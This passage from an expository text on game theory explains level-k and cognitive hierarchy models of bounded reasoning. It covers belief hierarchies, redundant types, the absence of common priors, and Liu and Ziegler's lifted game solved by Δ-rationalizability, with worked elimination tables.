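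A theorist also cannot cut the hierarchy off at some high order. One of Gossner and Veiel's examples has two states, good and bad. In the good state, two players each get 1 if they choose the same action, a or b, and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, b is better whatever the other player does. Type 0 is certain that the state is bad. Every higher type t is certain that the state is good and, as in the level-k model, that the opponent is type t−1. Type 0 chooses b, so type 1 expects b and chooses it too, and the same reasoning applies to every higher type. Type 50 shares its first fifty orders of belief with a player for whom the good state is common belief. That player can reasonably choose either action, but type 50 can reasonably choose only b.

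Gossner and Veiel reduce the space by fixing one game and keeping only what affects play in it. They describe a type by the set of its actions that survive each round of elimination, and ignore differences in beliefs that don't change these sets. For any finite game, a finite automaton (a device with finitely many states and rules for moving between them) generates all the possible descriptions. If we cap the number of levels, the lifted game is a finite game of this kind. The two ways of filling in level 0 then have the same description, because all of level 0's actions survive every round under either. Gossner and Veiel add that if a theorist also restricts players' conjectures, for example with an anchor, the reduced space would depend on the restriction.

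### Types with the same hierarchy

A hierarchy can also leave out something that affects play. Two types are redundant if they have the same private payoff information and the same hierarchy. Jeffrey Ely and Marcin Pęski, in *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* (2006), and Dekel and colleagues a year later found that redundant types can still have different reasonable choices.

In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Ann and Bob can bet on which of two states holds. Ann wins in one state and Bob in the other, and neither has any information about the state, so both think the odds are even. Placing a bet costs 4, and if both bet, the loser also pays the winner 12. The winner therefore gains 8 net and the loser loses 16, while anyone who bets alone loses 4. If each player has a single type, betting brings an expected loss of 4 whether or not the other bets, so neither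 should bet.

Each player now has two types, red and blue, with all four combinations equally likely. Ann wins when the colours match and Bob wins when they differ. Every type thinks the other player is equally likely to be red or blue, so every type still thinks the odds are even, and all of them know this about each other. The belief hierarchies are therefore the same as before. But a red Ann can now expect Bob to bet only if he is red, in which case she wins. Her bet then brings 8 half the time and −4 half the time, an average of 2. Betting is likewise worthwhile for a red Bob who expects only a blue Ann to bet, for a blue Ann who expects only a blue Bob to bet, and for a blue Bob who expects only a red Ann to bet. The four types form a circle in which each type's bet is a best reply to a bet by the next type, so elimination never removes any of these bets.

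The colours matter because they let a player connect what the opponent does with the state. Dekel and colleagues allow this connection even without colours. Under their solution concept, interim correlated rationalizability, a player may hold any conjecture that fits her beliefs about types and facts. Ann may then believe that Bob bets exactly when she would win, so betting survives in the version without colours as well. Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy always have the same actions left under this concept, whichever type spaces they come from. The defence for letting Ann link Bob's choice to a state he does not know is that the type space may describe only part of the situation, and Bob may have seen something correlated with the state that the theorist left out. Ely and Pęski keep the stricter rule that an opponent's action can depend only on his type, and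 instead enlarge the hierarchies to include what a player believes conditional on each state.

The difficulty mostly disappears in the lifted game. Battigalli and colleagues report that redundant types do not change the rationalizable actions when each player is uncertain only about payoff information that the opponent has. In the lifted game, a player's payoff depends only on her own level and the two actions, so a colour cannot reveal anything more about payoffs. Suppose we split level 1 into two identical copies and a level-2 player gives each a probability of 1/6. If level 1 has two equally good actions, the level-2 player may expect each copy to choose a different one. She could instead expect a single level-1 type to choose each action half the time, and her best reply would be the same.

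Redundant types can still add equilibria, even in a game with no payoff uncertainty. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they go to the same place, the café or the park, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, both go to the café, both go to the park, or each picks a place at random and they miss each other half the time. Now suppose each friend has a red and a blue type, which are equally likely, and their colours always match. In one new equilibrium, they go to the café when red and to the park when blue. They always meet and use both places equally often, which no equilibrium of the original game allows. A theorist combining reasoning levels with equilibrium therefore has to decide whether redundant types belong in the model.

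### Closed and open models

A closed model fixes a complete type space, which determines every belief of every type. An open model fixes the payoff types and perhaps some restrictions on beliefs, and leaves the rest unspecified. Strzalecki's model is closed and the lifted game is open. Liu and Ziegler compare this difference to the one between a Bayesian game, which has a full type space, and a game with payoff uncertainty.

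A closed model gives definite predictions and lets a theorist choose second-order beliefs directly, for example that level 2 suspects level 1 of underrating her. Bayesian equilibrium cannot be defined without a closed model. Liu and Ziegler's belief restrictions apply directly only to first-order beliefs, and they limit higher-order beliefs only because everyone believes that everyone satisfies them.

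However, a closed model requires numbers that nobody has measured, and its predictions can depend on them. In the running game with the anchor (D, r), let q be the probability that a level-2 player 1 assigns to her opponent being level 0. M is worth 3 − q to her and D is worth 1 + 2q, so she chooses M if q is below 2/3 and D if it is above. In the example, q is exactly 2/3, so she is indifferent. Values of 0.65 and 0.70 lead to different choices, but it would take remarkably good data to tell them apart in someone's belief about a stranger's level. An open model that requires only that she believe her opponent is of a lower level allows both M and D. The next section explains how to solve such models.

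Battigalli and colleagues also argue that applying a familiar solution method to a Bayesian game may bring in unstated assumptions. In the betting game, the hidden assumption was that a player's action is unrelated to the state once we know his type. They would rather state assumptions about rationality and beliefs openly and work out what follows from those alone.

Dekel and colleagues summarize a theorem by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi (2003) that connects the two kinds of model. An action survives elimination under a belief restriction exactly when a player uses it in an equilibrium of some type space where the restriction is common certainty. Solving one open model thus covers all the closed models that satisfy its restrictions, but the predictions may be broad.

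A closed model can also contain nearly every belief. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) defines a complete level-k type structure, in which the anchor is the only restriction on the players' hierarchies of beliefs. Every belief in the structure is fixed, but the structure contains every belief consistent with the anchor, so it rules out no more than an open model with the same anchor would.

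An open model seems better for finding out what a level-k assumption implies, because the numbers in a closed model would be guesses. To forecast the results of a particular experiment or fit a model to data, the theorist has to choose numbers anyway, and a closed model at least makes them explicit.

### Why level-k beliefs have no common prior

A common prior is a single lottery over all types, like the one in Harsanyi's price war. Each type's belief comes from conditioning that lottery on its own type. The conflict between the beliefs of level-2 and level-1 players already ruled out a common prior for level-k beliefs, and the same conflict arises between every pair of levels above 0.

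Let P(m, n) be the prior probability that player 1 is of level m and player 2 of level n, and suppose that every type has a positive probability. A level-m player 1 gives her opponent's level n the probability P(m, n), divided by the sum of her row. If m is at least 1, she is certain that n is lower than m, so P(m, n) must be zero whenever n is equal to m or higher. By the same argument for player 2, P(m, n) must be zero whenever n is at least 1 and m is equal to n or higher. Any two levels above 0 fall under at least one of these conditions. The table shows which player's certainty rules out each pair:

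| | He is level 0 | He is level 1 | He is level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She is level 0** | possible | possible | possible |
| **She is level 1** | possible | both | hers |
| **She is level 2** | possible | his | both |

Every pair with both players above level 0 has probability zero. A level-2 player 1 who conditions on her own level would then be certain that she faces level 0, and could not assign probability 1/3 to level 1. The conflict is sharper in the classic level-k model, where she is certain that she faces level 1. Because that pair has probability zero, her own type must have probability zero too.

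The belief b made no difference to play, but it affects whether a common prior exists. If levels stop at 1, a common prior exists for some choices of b. For example, if the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability one third, level 1 is certain of facing level 0, and level 0 thinks both levels are equally likely. If level 0 were instead certain of facing level 0, the pair (0, 1) would have probability zero, and so would player 2's level-1 type. Once some type above level 0 puts weight on an opponent who is also above level 0, no choice of b gives a common prior. One can formally restore a common prior by giving the types that prevent it probability zero, since conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined and their beliefs may then be anything. But such a prior no longer explains where those beliefs come from.

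Battigalli and colleagues note that one can always find a separate prior for each player that yields her types' beliefs. The players can then disagree before either has learned anything. For example, if player 1's prior gives each of her own levels one third, it gives the pair (2, 1) a probability of 1/9. Player 2's prior must give that pair zero, because his level-1 type is certain that player 1 is level 0.

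The cognitive hierarchy model has this problem too, even though all its players start from the same distribution f. Each player above level 0 keeps only the part of f below their own level, as if they had learned that the opponent's level is lower. When two such players meet, they cannot both be right. If their levels differ, the lower player is wrong, and if their levels are equal, both are. With the average level of 1.5 that fits many games, about 78 per cent of people are above level 0, so if people meet at random, at least one player is wrong in about 60 per cent of pairs.

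Players would still be too overconfident for a common prior that gives weight to all levels if those above level 0 allowed for opponents of their own level but not higher ones. The same argument would then rule out every pair of unequal levels above 0, so a level-3 player could put weight on levels 0 and 3 but not on 1 or 2. A common prior over all levels requires some players to think that they may be facing someone more sophisticated. Liu and Ziegler say that the lifted game can accommodate such beliefs, though they do not study them.

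Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, calls a game consistent if a basic probability distribution generates all the players' beliefs, and inconsistent if none does. He proves that this distribution is essentially unique when it exists. He recommends a consistent model unless there are special reasons against one, but shows that his theory also extends to inconsistent games. He also discusses games that only appear inconsistent because the theorist described the players' private information too narrowly. A broader description cannot make level-k beliefs consistent, because the argument above holds whatever else we add to the types, as long as every type above level 0 is certain that its opponent's level is lower.

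Level-k models fit Harsanyi's exception as well as any models do, since a consistent model would remove the overconfidence that Camerer and colleagues wanted to describe. Requiring a common prior would also restrict the behaviour a model can allow. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on Types*, measure the distance between types by how differently they can behave in games. They find that types from finite type spaces come arbitrarily close to any type, but that finite types with a common prior do not. A theorist therefore loses little by using a small type space, like the one with three levels, but may lose a great deal by requiring a common prior. Rationalizability does not require one, because one can work out which actions survive for each type separately, from that type's own beliefs.

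## Solving the lifted game when beliefs are only partly specified

An open model does not give each type a single belief, so a theorist cannot work out a single best reply for each type. She can instead find all the actions that some permitted belief would justify, as ordinary elimination does for the original game. Pierpaolo Battigalli extended this approach to games with private information in a 1999 working paper, *Rationalizability in Incomplete Information Games*. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) developed it into a general method called Δ-rationalizability, where Δ stands for the restrictions that the theorist places on beliefs. Liu and Ziegler use this method to solve the lifted game.

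### The procedure

The theorist first decides which conjectures each type may hold, and calls this set Δ(θ) for type θ. A conjecture in the lifted game covers the opponent's type and action together, so a restriction can limit what a type believes about the opponent's level, about his behaviour, or about how the two are connected. She then eliminates pairs, each consisting of a type and an action:

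- Round 0: keep every pair.
- Round n + 1: keep the pair (θ, a) if it survived round n and Δ(θ) contains a conjecture that makes a a best reply for type θ and gives probability one to the opponent's pairs that survived round n.

An action is Δ-rationalizable for a type if that action-type pair survives every round. If a round removes no pairs, later rounds won't remove any either, because they would apply the same test to the same pairs.

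The procedure removes pairs because an action can be reasonable for one type and not for another. In the running game, for example, round 1 removes r for every type of player 2 except type 0. If each player had only one type and there were no restrictions, the procedure would be the same as ordinary elimination in G.

Different types can face different restrictions on their beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a planner who, like King Solomon, wants to award an object to whichever of two people values it more. The two people know who that is, but the planner doesn't. The first person's value is 2 or 3 and the second's is 1 or 2. A first person with value 2 must therefore be certain that the second has value 1, while a second person with value 2 must be certain that the first has value 3. The planner asks both whether they want to enter an auction. If only one enters, that person gets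 the object free. If both enter, each pays a fee and then bids. After five rounds of elimination under these restrictions, the person who values the object less always stays out, and the other gets it for nothing.

### What the rounds assume

A rational player whose conjecture satisfies the restrictions chooses an action that survives round 1 for her type. If she also believes that her opponent is rational and that his conjecture satisfies the restrictions, her action survives round 2. Each further round adds one order of belief, so n rounds correspond to rationality and n − 1 orders of belief in it. The actions that survive every round are exactly those consistent with the assumptions that the players are rational, their conjectures satisfy the restrictions, and there is common belief in both of these facts.

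The players also have common belief in the restrictions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the only restriction is that each player believes her opponent is of a lower type. A type-3 player then believes that her opponent is below her, that he believes she is below him, that he believes she believes he is below her, and so on. She needs these higher-order beliefs to predict what he will do.

In games with several moves, a player may see something she had thought impossible and must then decide what to believe about her opponent. Battigalli and Siniscalchi assume that she credits him with as much sophistication as his moves allow. *Interactive Epistemology in Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2007) shows that a weaker version of the procedure requires only that the players are certain at the start of each other's rationality and of the restrictions. The lifted game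 has one simultaneous move, so nobody can be surprised before choosing, and the two versions give the same result.

Some restrictions conflict with rationality and leave a type with no actions. Suppose a theorist requires player 1's type 2 to be certain that she faces player 2's type 1 and that he chooses r. Round 1 removes r for that type of player 2. In round 2, the only conjecture player 1's type 2 may hold gives probability one to an eliminated type-action pair, so none of her actions survives. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that this cannot happen in a finite game if the restrictions concern only the opponent's payoff type. It can happen if they also concern his behaviour, as every restriction that includes an anchor does.

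### Two weak restrictions

Liu and Ziegler start with two restrictions that they regard as common to models of bounded reasoning. For a given anchor p, every type k from 1 upwards must satisfy both:

- K1: if she thinks her opponent may be of type 0, she expects type 0 to behave according to the anchor. In symbols, if μ(type 0) > 0, then μ(· | type 0) is the anchor for the opponent's role.
- K2: she gives positive probability only to opponents of types 0 to k − 1.

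They call the actions that survive under K1 and K2 downward rationalizable. Type 0 faces no restriction and keeps every action.

K1 limits only what a player expects from type 0, so she may think type 0 likely, unlikely or impossible. K2 limits which types she considers, but not how likely she thinks each one is. Together they leave type 1 with a single conjecture, since she must be certain of facing type 0 and expect it to play the anchor. For type 2 and above, infinitely many conjectures satisfy both.

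The procedure rules out some conjectures that the restrictions allow. Suppose the anchor is (D, r) and player 1's type 2 thinks player 2 is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1. Under K1, she cannot expect c from type 0. Neither restriction prevents her from expecting r from type 1, but the procedure excludes that conjecture from round 2 on, because r does not survive round 1 for player 2's type 1.

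Because K1 concerns behaviour, it could leave some types with no actions if type 0 did not have a zero payoff. With that payoff, type 0 keeps all its actions in every round. Every higher type may be certain of facing type 0, so its best reply to the anchor always survives. If type 0 had the original payoffs instead, round 1 would remove r for player 2's type 0, but K1 would still require player 1's type 1 to expect r. Player 1's type 1 would then have no permitted conjecture in round 2.

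### The running game with the anchor (D, r)

Each cell in this table lists player 1's remaining actions and then player 2's.

| Type k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | U, M, D; l, c, r | U, M, D; l, c, r | U, M, D; l, c, r | U, M, D; l, c, r |
| **1** | D; c | D; c | D; c | D; c |
| **2** | U, M, D; l, c | M, D; c | M, D; c | M, D; c |
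| **3** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M, D; l, c | M, D; l, c | M, D; l, c |
| **4 and above** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M, D; l, c | U, M, D; l, c | U, M, D; l, c |

Player 1's type 1 expects r and chooses D, and Player 2's type 1 expects D and chooses c. Neither type has anything more to work out after the first round.

After one round, player 1's type 2 still has all three actions, because she has not yet worked out what player 2's type 1 would do. If she expects l from him, U is her best reply. In round 2 she must expect c from type 1 and r from type 0. U then always gives her 1 less than M, so it is eliminated. As the previous section showed, M is best if she gives type 0 a probability of at most 2/3, and D is best if she gives it at least 2/3, so both survive. Player 2's type 2 expects D from both type 0 and type 1 of player 1, so only c survives for him, whatever weights he gives them.

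Type 3 needs one more round. After two rounds, player 1's type 3 can still justify U by expecting l from player 2's type 2, for whom l survived the first round. By round 3 she knows that type 2 chooses c, which eliminates U for her too. Player 2's type 3 keeps l, because he may expect M from a type-2 opponent. If he gives M probability m and D probability 1 − m, his expected payoff is 1 + m from l and 2 − m from c, so he chooses l when m is at least one half. The cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5 sets m at 0.31, so he chooses c.

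Player 1 can choose U if her type is 4 or higher, no matter how many rounds the procedure runs. She may expect l from type 3, who may expect M from type 2, who may expect c from type 1, who expects D from type 0. U is best for her only if she gives l a probability of at least one half. The only action that no type above 0 can choose is r, which is strictly dominated in the original game.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove the link between open and closed models, described in the previous section, by turning every surviving pair into a Harsanyi type. For example, one level-2 Harsanyi type of player 1 is certain of facing type 0 and chooses D, while another is certain of facing type 1 and chooses M. The resulting type space has a Bayesian equilibrium in which each surviving action is chosen by at least one type. Their proof assumes finitely many payoff types, but capping the levels at any number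 does not affect the types up to that cap, since each type considers only opponents at lower levels.

### The anchors (U, l) and uniform

Now suppose that the anchor is (U, l), the only equilibrium of the original game:

| Type k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | U; l | U; l | U; l | U; l |
| **2** | U, M, D; l, c | U; l | U; l | U; l |
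| **3** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M; l, c | U; l | U; l |
| **4 and above** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M; l, c | U, M; l | U; l |

Every type from 1 upwards ends with U or l. Types 4 and above pass through the same four rounds of elimination as in the original game. Type 1 needs only one round because the anchor gives her the right prediction about her opponent and she replies to it, not because she is better at the game.

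The two anchors have different effects on types that haven't finished reasoning. After two rounds, D has been eliminated for player 1's type 3 under the anchor (U, l) but not under (D, r). D is worth choosing only if r is likely enough. No rational player 2 of type 1 or above chooses r, so after round 1 player 1 can expect r only from type 0, and only if the anchor includes it. Under (U, l), a best reply to type 0 is never an action that elimination in G has removed.

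The uniform anchor gives results in between. Player 1 chooses M as type 1. From type 2 upwards, both U and M remain possible for player 1, but M is optimal only if player 1 puts a probability of at least 3/4 on type 0. Player 2 chooses l at every level above 0. Weak restrictions on beliefs can therefore give quite sharp predictions, but in this game that depends heavily on the anchor. A later section considers which predictions remain when the anchor is unknown.

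### Reasoning beyond k steps changes nothing

Liu and Ziegler's Proposition 1 is that, for every type k, any action that survives k rounds also survives all later rounds. So in the tables, the entries for type k don't change after column k.

The proof starts with type 0, whose actions never change. Type 1 considers only type 0, so her prediction is complete at the start and her choice is settled after round 1. Type 2 considers types 0 and 1, which are both settled after round 1, so she is settled after round 2. In general, a type-k player considers only types that have settled after k − 1 rounds, so she is settled after round k.

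This makes precise the claim that types in the lifted game can reason without limit but need not. The stopping point follows from K1, K2 and common belief in them, not from any limit on the types' ability to reason. Liu and Ziegler present the result as a formal version of the view that people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to.

The proof depends on players considering only opponents of strictly lower levels. Suppose K2 also allowed opponents of a player's own level, and take the anchor (U, l). Player 1's type 1 could then think she faces another type 1, and he could think the same about her. After round 1, both c and D would remain possible for these types. Round 2 would remove D, round 3 would remove c and round 4 would remove M. Type 1 would need four rounds because the two types' choices would depend on each other.

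As in the two-player beauty contest, k is only an upper limit on the number of rounds that matter. With the anchor (D, r), types 4 and above have no strategies eliminated after round 1.

### Higher types have more options

By Proposition 2, which concerns the rows of the tables, every action that survives a given number of rounds for type k, where k is at least 1, also survives that many rounds for type k + 1. The same holds for actions that survive every round.

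For k ≥ 1, type k + 1 keeps every action that type k keeps, because every conjecture permitted for type k is also permitted for type k + 1. K1 is the same for both, and K2 lets type k + 1 consider all the opponents that type k considers, plus one more. For example, if type 2 can justify D by being nearly certain of facing type 0, type 3 can hold the same conjecture and choose D too. With the anchor (D, r), player 1's final options grow from D at type 1 to M and D at types 2 and 3, and to all three actions from type 4 on. The result does not extend to type 0, who keeps every action.

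In the original game, more reasoning has the opposite effect, and four rounds leave player 1 with only U. Each round adds an assumption about her opponent's reasoning, so she can hold fewer conjectures. In the lifted game, a higher type can hold more conjectures because she considers more kinds of opponents. A player of type 10 may understand the game perfectly and still choose D, because K2 allows her to think that her opponent is almost certainly naive.

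D survives at high levels only because players there may still reply to level 0. In a December 2026 note, Liu and Ziegler let players above level 1 reply only to level 1 or higher, and prove that every action still available above level 1 survives at least two rounds of elimination in the original game. In the running game with the anchor (D, r), D would then appear only at level 1. M would still be available at every higher level, although elimination in the original game removes it in round four. So even under this stricter rule, players at high levels would not behave like players who have completed the elimination.

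### Keeping n and k apart

The tables need two numbers because n counts the rounds of reasoning about rationality and the restrictions, while k determines which opponents a player thinks possible. As n rises along a row, her type stays the same, so the set of actions can only shrink. Moving down a column from type 1 adds possible opponents without adding reasoning, so the set can only grow. Both numbers rise along the diagonal, where n equals k, but each entry there is already the type's final set, so these sets can also only grow from type 1 on.

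The most common mistake is to read k as the round of elimination in the original game. Round 2 leaves player 1 with U and M, but her type 2 under the anchor (D, r) ends with M and D. She keeps D, which round 2 removes, and loses U, the only action that survives all rounds. The mistake is easy to make because in the classic level-k model a level-k choice always survives k rounds of elimination. But that property depends on a stronger belief restriction than K2. The next section introduces this stronger restriction.

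In a level-k model, the choices at one level also need not be a subset of those at the level below. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), Schipper and Zhou note that Δ-rationalizability is a procedure for reducing the set of strategies, whereas level-k thinking is not. In the running game, for example, the level-k model has player 1 choose D at level 1 and M at level 2. The difference matters more in games with several moves, where Schipper and Zhou find that the outcomes of their level-k solution with uniform starting beliefs are unrelated to those of the corresponding version of rationalizability. In simultaneous games, the two are connected.

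K1 restricts only what other players expect of level-0 players, who need not exist, though people also misread it as a prediction about them. An experimenter who never observes r has therefore learned nothing about whether higher types expect it.

The distinction also affects what an observer can infer from a choice. Suppose that player 1 chooses U and that the anchor really is (D, r). If she has completed her reasoning, she must be of type 4 or above. But U is also available to a type-2 player after one round and to a type-3 player after one or two, because they have not yet worked out that their opponents will choose c. An observer who sees U can therefore conclude only that she is of type 4 or above or that she stopped reasoning too soon. M is available to every type from 2 upwards after any number of rounds, and D to every type from 1 upwards, so neither choice reveals how many rounds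 she completed.

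## Choosing beliefs that reproduce level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

K1 and K2 allow more choices than either classic model. With the anchor (D, r), they let player 1's type 2 choose M or D, but a level-2 player in the level-k model chooses only M. Liu and Ziegler recover the level-k model by adding a restriction on which lower level a player expects to face, and the cognitive hierarchy model by instead fixing how likely she thinks each lower level is. The elimination procedure stays the same in both cases.

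### An opponent exactly one level lower

For the level-k model, Liu and Ziegler add this restriction for every type k from 1 upwards:

- KL: type k gives positive probability only to the opponent's type k − 1.

Type 1 is certain of facing type 0, as under K2. Type 2 is now certain of facing type 1, type 3 of facing type 2, and so on. K1 concerns what a player expects type 0 to do, so it now restricts only type 1. The anchor affects higher types only through the choices they expect from the types below them.

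KL fixes the opponent's level but leaves open what he will do. Theorem 1 in the October 2025 version of their paper gives the actions that type k has left after n rounds:

- If n is less than k, they are exactly the n-rationalizable actions of the original game.
- If n is at least k, they are exactly the level-k choices for the anchor.

The proof is by induction on the type. Type 1 starts with all her actions and can hold only one conjecture, so after round 1 she keeps only the best replies to the anchor, which are the level-1 choices. Now suppose that the theorem holds for type k. In round n, type k + 1 may hold any conjecture over the actions that type k still had after n − 1 rounds. While n − 1 is less than k, those are the (n − 1)-rationalizable actions, so she keeps every best reply to a conjecture over them. These are, by definition, the n-rationalizable actions. After k rounds, type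 k has only his level-k choices left, so in round k + 1 she keeps only the best replies to those, which are the level-(k + 1) choices. Later rounds change nothing because type k's remaining actions stay the same.

With the anchor (D, r), the running game gives the following table, with player 1's remaining actions first in each cell:

| Type k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 or more |
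|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | D; c | D; c | D; c | D; c |
| **2** | U, M, D; l, c | M; c | M; c | M; c |
| **3** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M; l, c | M; l | M; l |
| **4 and above** | U, M, D; l, c | U, M; l, c | U, M; l | U; l |

Player 1's type 3 is certain that she faces player 2's type 2. After one round she knows only that he will choose l or c, so in round 2 she eliminates D, just as she would in the original game. After two rounds she knows that he will choose c, so in round 3 she eliminates U and is left with the level-3 choice, M. Player 1's type 2 can no longer choose D, which she could justify under K1 and K2 only by thinking that type 0 was likely. Higher types also no longer have more options than lower ones. Player 1's final choice is D at type 1, M at types 2 and 3, and U from type 4 on.

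The theorem adds a condition to the usual reading of the level-k model. A type-k player makes the level-k choice only if she completes at least k rounds of reasoning. A type-3 player 1 who stops after two rounds may choose U, although no level-3 player in the classic model would. This is why Liu and Ziegler describe their foundation for the classic models as having "an important nuance".

A player can reach her level-k choice all at once. In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of money units from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20. Every request is a best reply to another, so elimination removes nothing under complete information. If the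 anchor is 20, a type-3 player still has all ten requests after two rounds, then eliminates all but 17 in the third.

### When the anchor stops mattering

The anchor determines type 1's choice in round 1, which determines type 2's choice in round 2, and so on, so it cannot affect type k before round k. Until then, type k eliminates the same actions as a player of the original game. If elimination in the original game leaves each player with a single action by round k, type k chooses that action whatever the anchor is.

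This is why types 4 and above choose U and l in the running game whatever the anchor. Player 2's type 3 also chooses l whatever the anchor, because l is the only column left after three rounds. Player 1 still has both U and M after three rounds, so her type 3's choice depends on the anchor. She chooses M if the anchor is (D, r) and U if it is (U, l).

This argument works only in games that elimination solves. In the 11–20 game, starting from 20, levels 1 to 9 ask for 19 down to 11, level 10 asks for 20, and level 11 asks for 19 again. Starting from 15, level 1 asks for 14 and later levels follow the same cycle, so the two anchors lead to different requests at every level. A high level isn't a sign of sophistication here, since levels 1, 11 and 21 all make the same request.

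### A fixed spread of lower levels

For the cognitive hierarchy model, Liu and Ziegler keep K1 and K2 and replace KL with a restriction that uses the level distribution f:

- KC: type k gives each lower type t the probability f_k(t), the share of level t among levels 0 to k − 1.

By Theorem 2, the actions that type k has left after k or more rounds are exactly her choices in the cognitive hierarchy model with the same anchor and the same f. Type 1 is certain of facing type 0, so the result holds for her as before. Suppose it holds for types 1 to k, so that after k rounds each has only its cognitive hierarchy choices left. Type k + 1 must then believe that the levels have their shares under f, that type 0 follows the anchor, and that types 1 to k choose among their cognitive hierarchy choices. The beliefs of a level-(k + 1) player in the cognitive hierarchy model meet the same three conditions,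 so the best replies are the same.

Liu had proved a similar result in the 2024 forerunner, but only "generically", meaning outside exceptional cases, most obviously ties between actions. Applied work often assumes a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing each tied action equally often, whereas common belief in rationality allows a player to expect any of the tied actions. The joint paper avoids this problem by defining the cognitive hierarchy solution to include every tied action.

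Liu and Ziegler's example has a tie in it. They use the anchor (D, r) and a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, in which level 0 makes up half of the population and each further level is half as common as the one below it. The types then have these beliefs:

| Type | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | – | – | – |
| **2** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | – |
| **3** | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | – |
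| **4** | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

The weight on level 0 falls as the type rises but always stays above one half. Level 0 chooses D, so every type of player 2 from 1 upwards believes that D is more likely than not. Player 2 does better with c than with l whenever he believes this, so these types have only c left after one round.

Player 1 needs up to two rounds. U is at least as good as M only if l has a probability of at least 1/2, which is impossible when r has a probability above 1/2. After round 1, D remains for every type, and M also remains for types 2 and above, because they may expect every opponent above level 0 to choose c. In round 2, they know that these opponents choose c. Type 2 assigns level 0 a probability of exactly 2/3, at which M and D tie, so both remain. For type 3, the expected payoff is 17/7 from M and 15/7 from D, and M is also better for every higher type.

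| Type k | After 1 round | After 2 or more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | D; c | D; c |
| **2** | M, D; c | M, D; c |
| **3 and above** | M, D; c | M; c |

Liu and Ziegler's table also shows l surviving the first round for player 2's types 4 and above. This is a mistake, because type 4 assigns D a probability of at least 8/15 and every higher type assigns it more than one half.

Theorem 2 has no counterpart to the first half of Theorem 1. Under KL, a type above 1 rules out type 0, so she reasons like a player of the original game until the anchor affects her. Under KC, every type must put a weight of at least f(0) on type 0 from the first round on. The July 2025 version of the paper, which numbers the two theorems 2 and 3, describes the result of too little reasoning under KC as "an even coarser set" than the n-rationalizable actions. The example does not fit that description, because after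 three rounds player 2's type 4 has only c left, while ordinary elimination leaves him only l, so neither set contains the other.

### Which types respect elimination in the original game

Liu and Ziegler compare the two models more systematically by asking which types behave as if they had reasoned about the original game. They look for types that have only n-rationalizable actions left after n rounds of elimination in the lifted game. Such a type can be called consistent at order n.

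Under KL, type n is consistent for every n, whatever the anchor, because her level-n choices survive n rounds of elimination in the original game. Every higher type is also consistent and has all the n-rationalizable actions left. Together, the consistent types therefore have exactly the n-rationalizable actions. Types below n may not be consistent. In the running game with the anchor (D, r), for example, player 1's type 1 chooses D however long she reasons, but D does not survive round 2.

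Under KC, every type from 1 upwards is consistent at order 1, because none of them chooses a strictly dominated action. Liu and Ziegler prove that no stronger result holds in general. Their example uses the running game, the anchor (D, r) and a population mostly at level 0, with f(0) = (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) and f(k) = ε^k for every higher level, where ε is between 0 and 1/4. If ε is 0.1, about 89 per cent of the population is at level 0, 10 per cent at level 1 and 1 per cent at level 2.

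For any ε below 1/4, level 0 makes up more than two thirds of the population, and each player gives it at least that much weight. So every type of player 1 expects r with probability above 2/3. Her expected payoff is above 7/3 from D, below 7/3 from M and below 5/3 from U, whatever she expects from the other levels. She chooses D at every level and after every round, so none of her types is consistent at order 2 or above.

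Estimates from data put far fewer people at level 0 than the extreme distribution does, but the failure also occurs under less extreme distributions, only later. With a Poisson distribution and an average level of 1.5, or with the geometric distribution, player 2 chooses c at every level from 1 upwards. Round 3 of ordinary elimination removes c, so none of his types is consistent from order 3 on. Player 1 always chooses M or D, so none of her types is consistent from order 4 on.

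The problem does not arise if the anchor contains only rationalizable actions. A best reply to rationalizable actions is itself rationalizable, so level 1 also chooses a rationalizable action. Level 2 then replies to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, which contains only rationalizable actions, and the same holds at every higher level. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, all types choose it regardless of the anchor.

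### Keeping the original game

Brandenburger and colleagues also looked for the beliefs behind level-k choices, but they left the game unchanged, so there is no level-0 player with a zero payoff and everyone knows the payoffs of G. They give each player epistemic types, each of which is a probability distribution over the opponent's action and epistemic type. An epistemic type therefore determines what a player expects her opponent to do, what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on. These beliefs are about actions, whereas those in the type spaces described earlier were about levels.

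Brandenburger and colleagues introduce the anchor by sorting the epistemic types into groups:

- A 1-type expects the opponent to act according to the anchor.
- A (k + 1)-type is certain that the opponent is a k-type.
- Every type belongs to at least one group.

These conditions do not yet guarantee level-k choices. In the running game, a 2-type of player 1 must be certain that player 2 expects D from her, but she need not expect him to play his best reply, c. If the only 2-type in the structure expects r, she does not believe that player 2 is rational, so no 2-type meets the conditions that usually justify level-2 choices. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore focus on complete structures, in which every belief that assigns probability 1 to facing a k-type is held by some (k + 1)-type.

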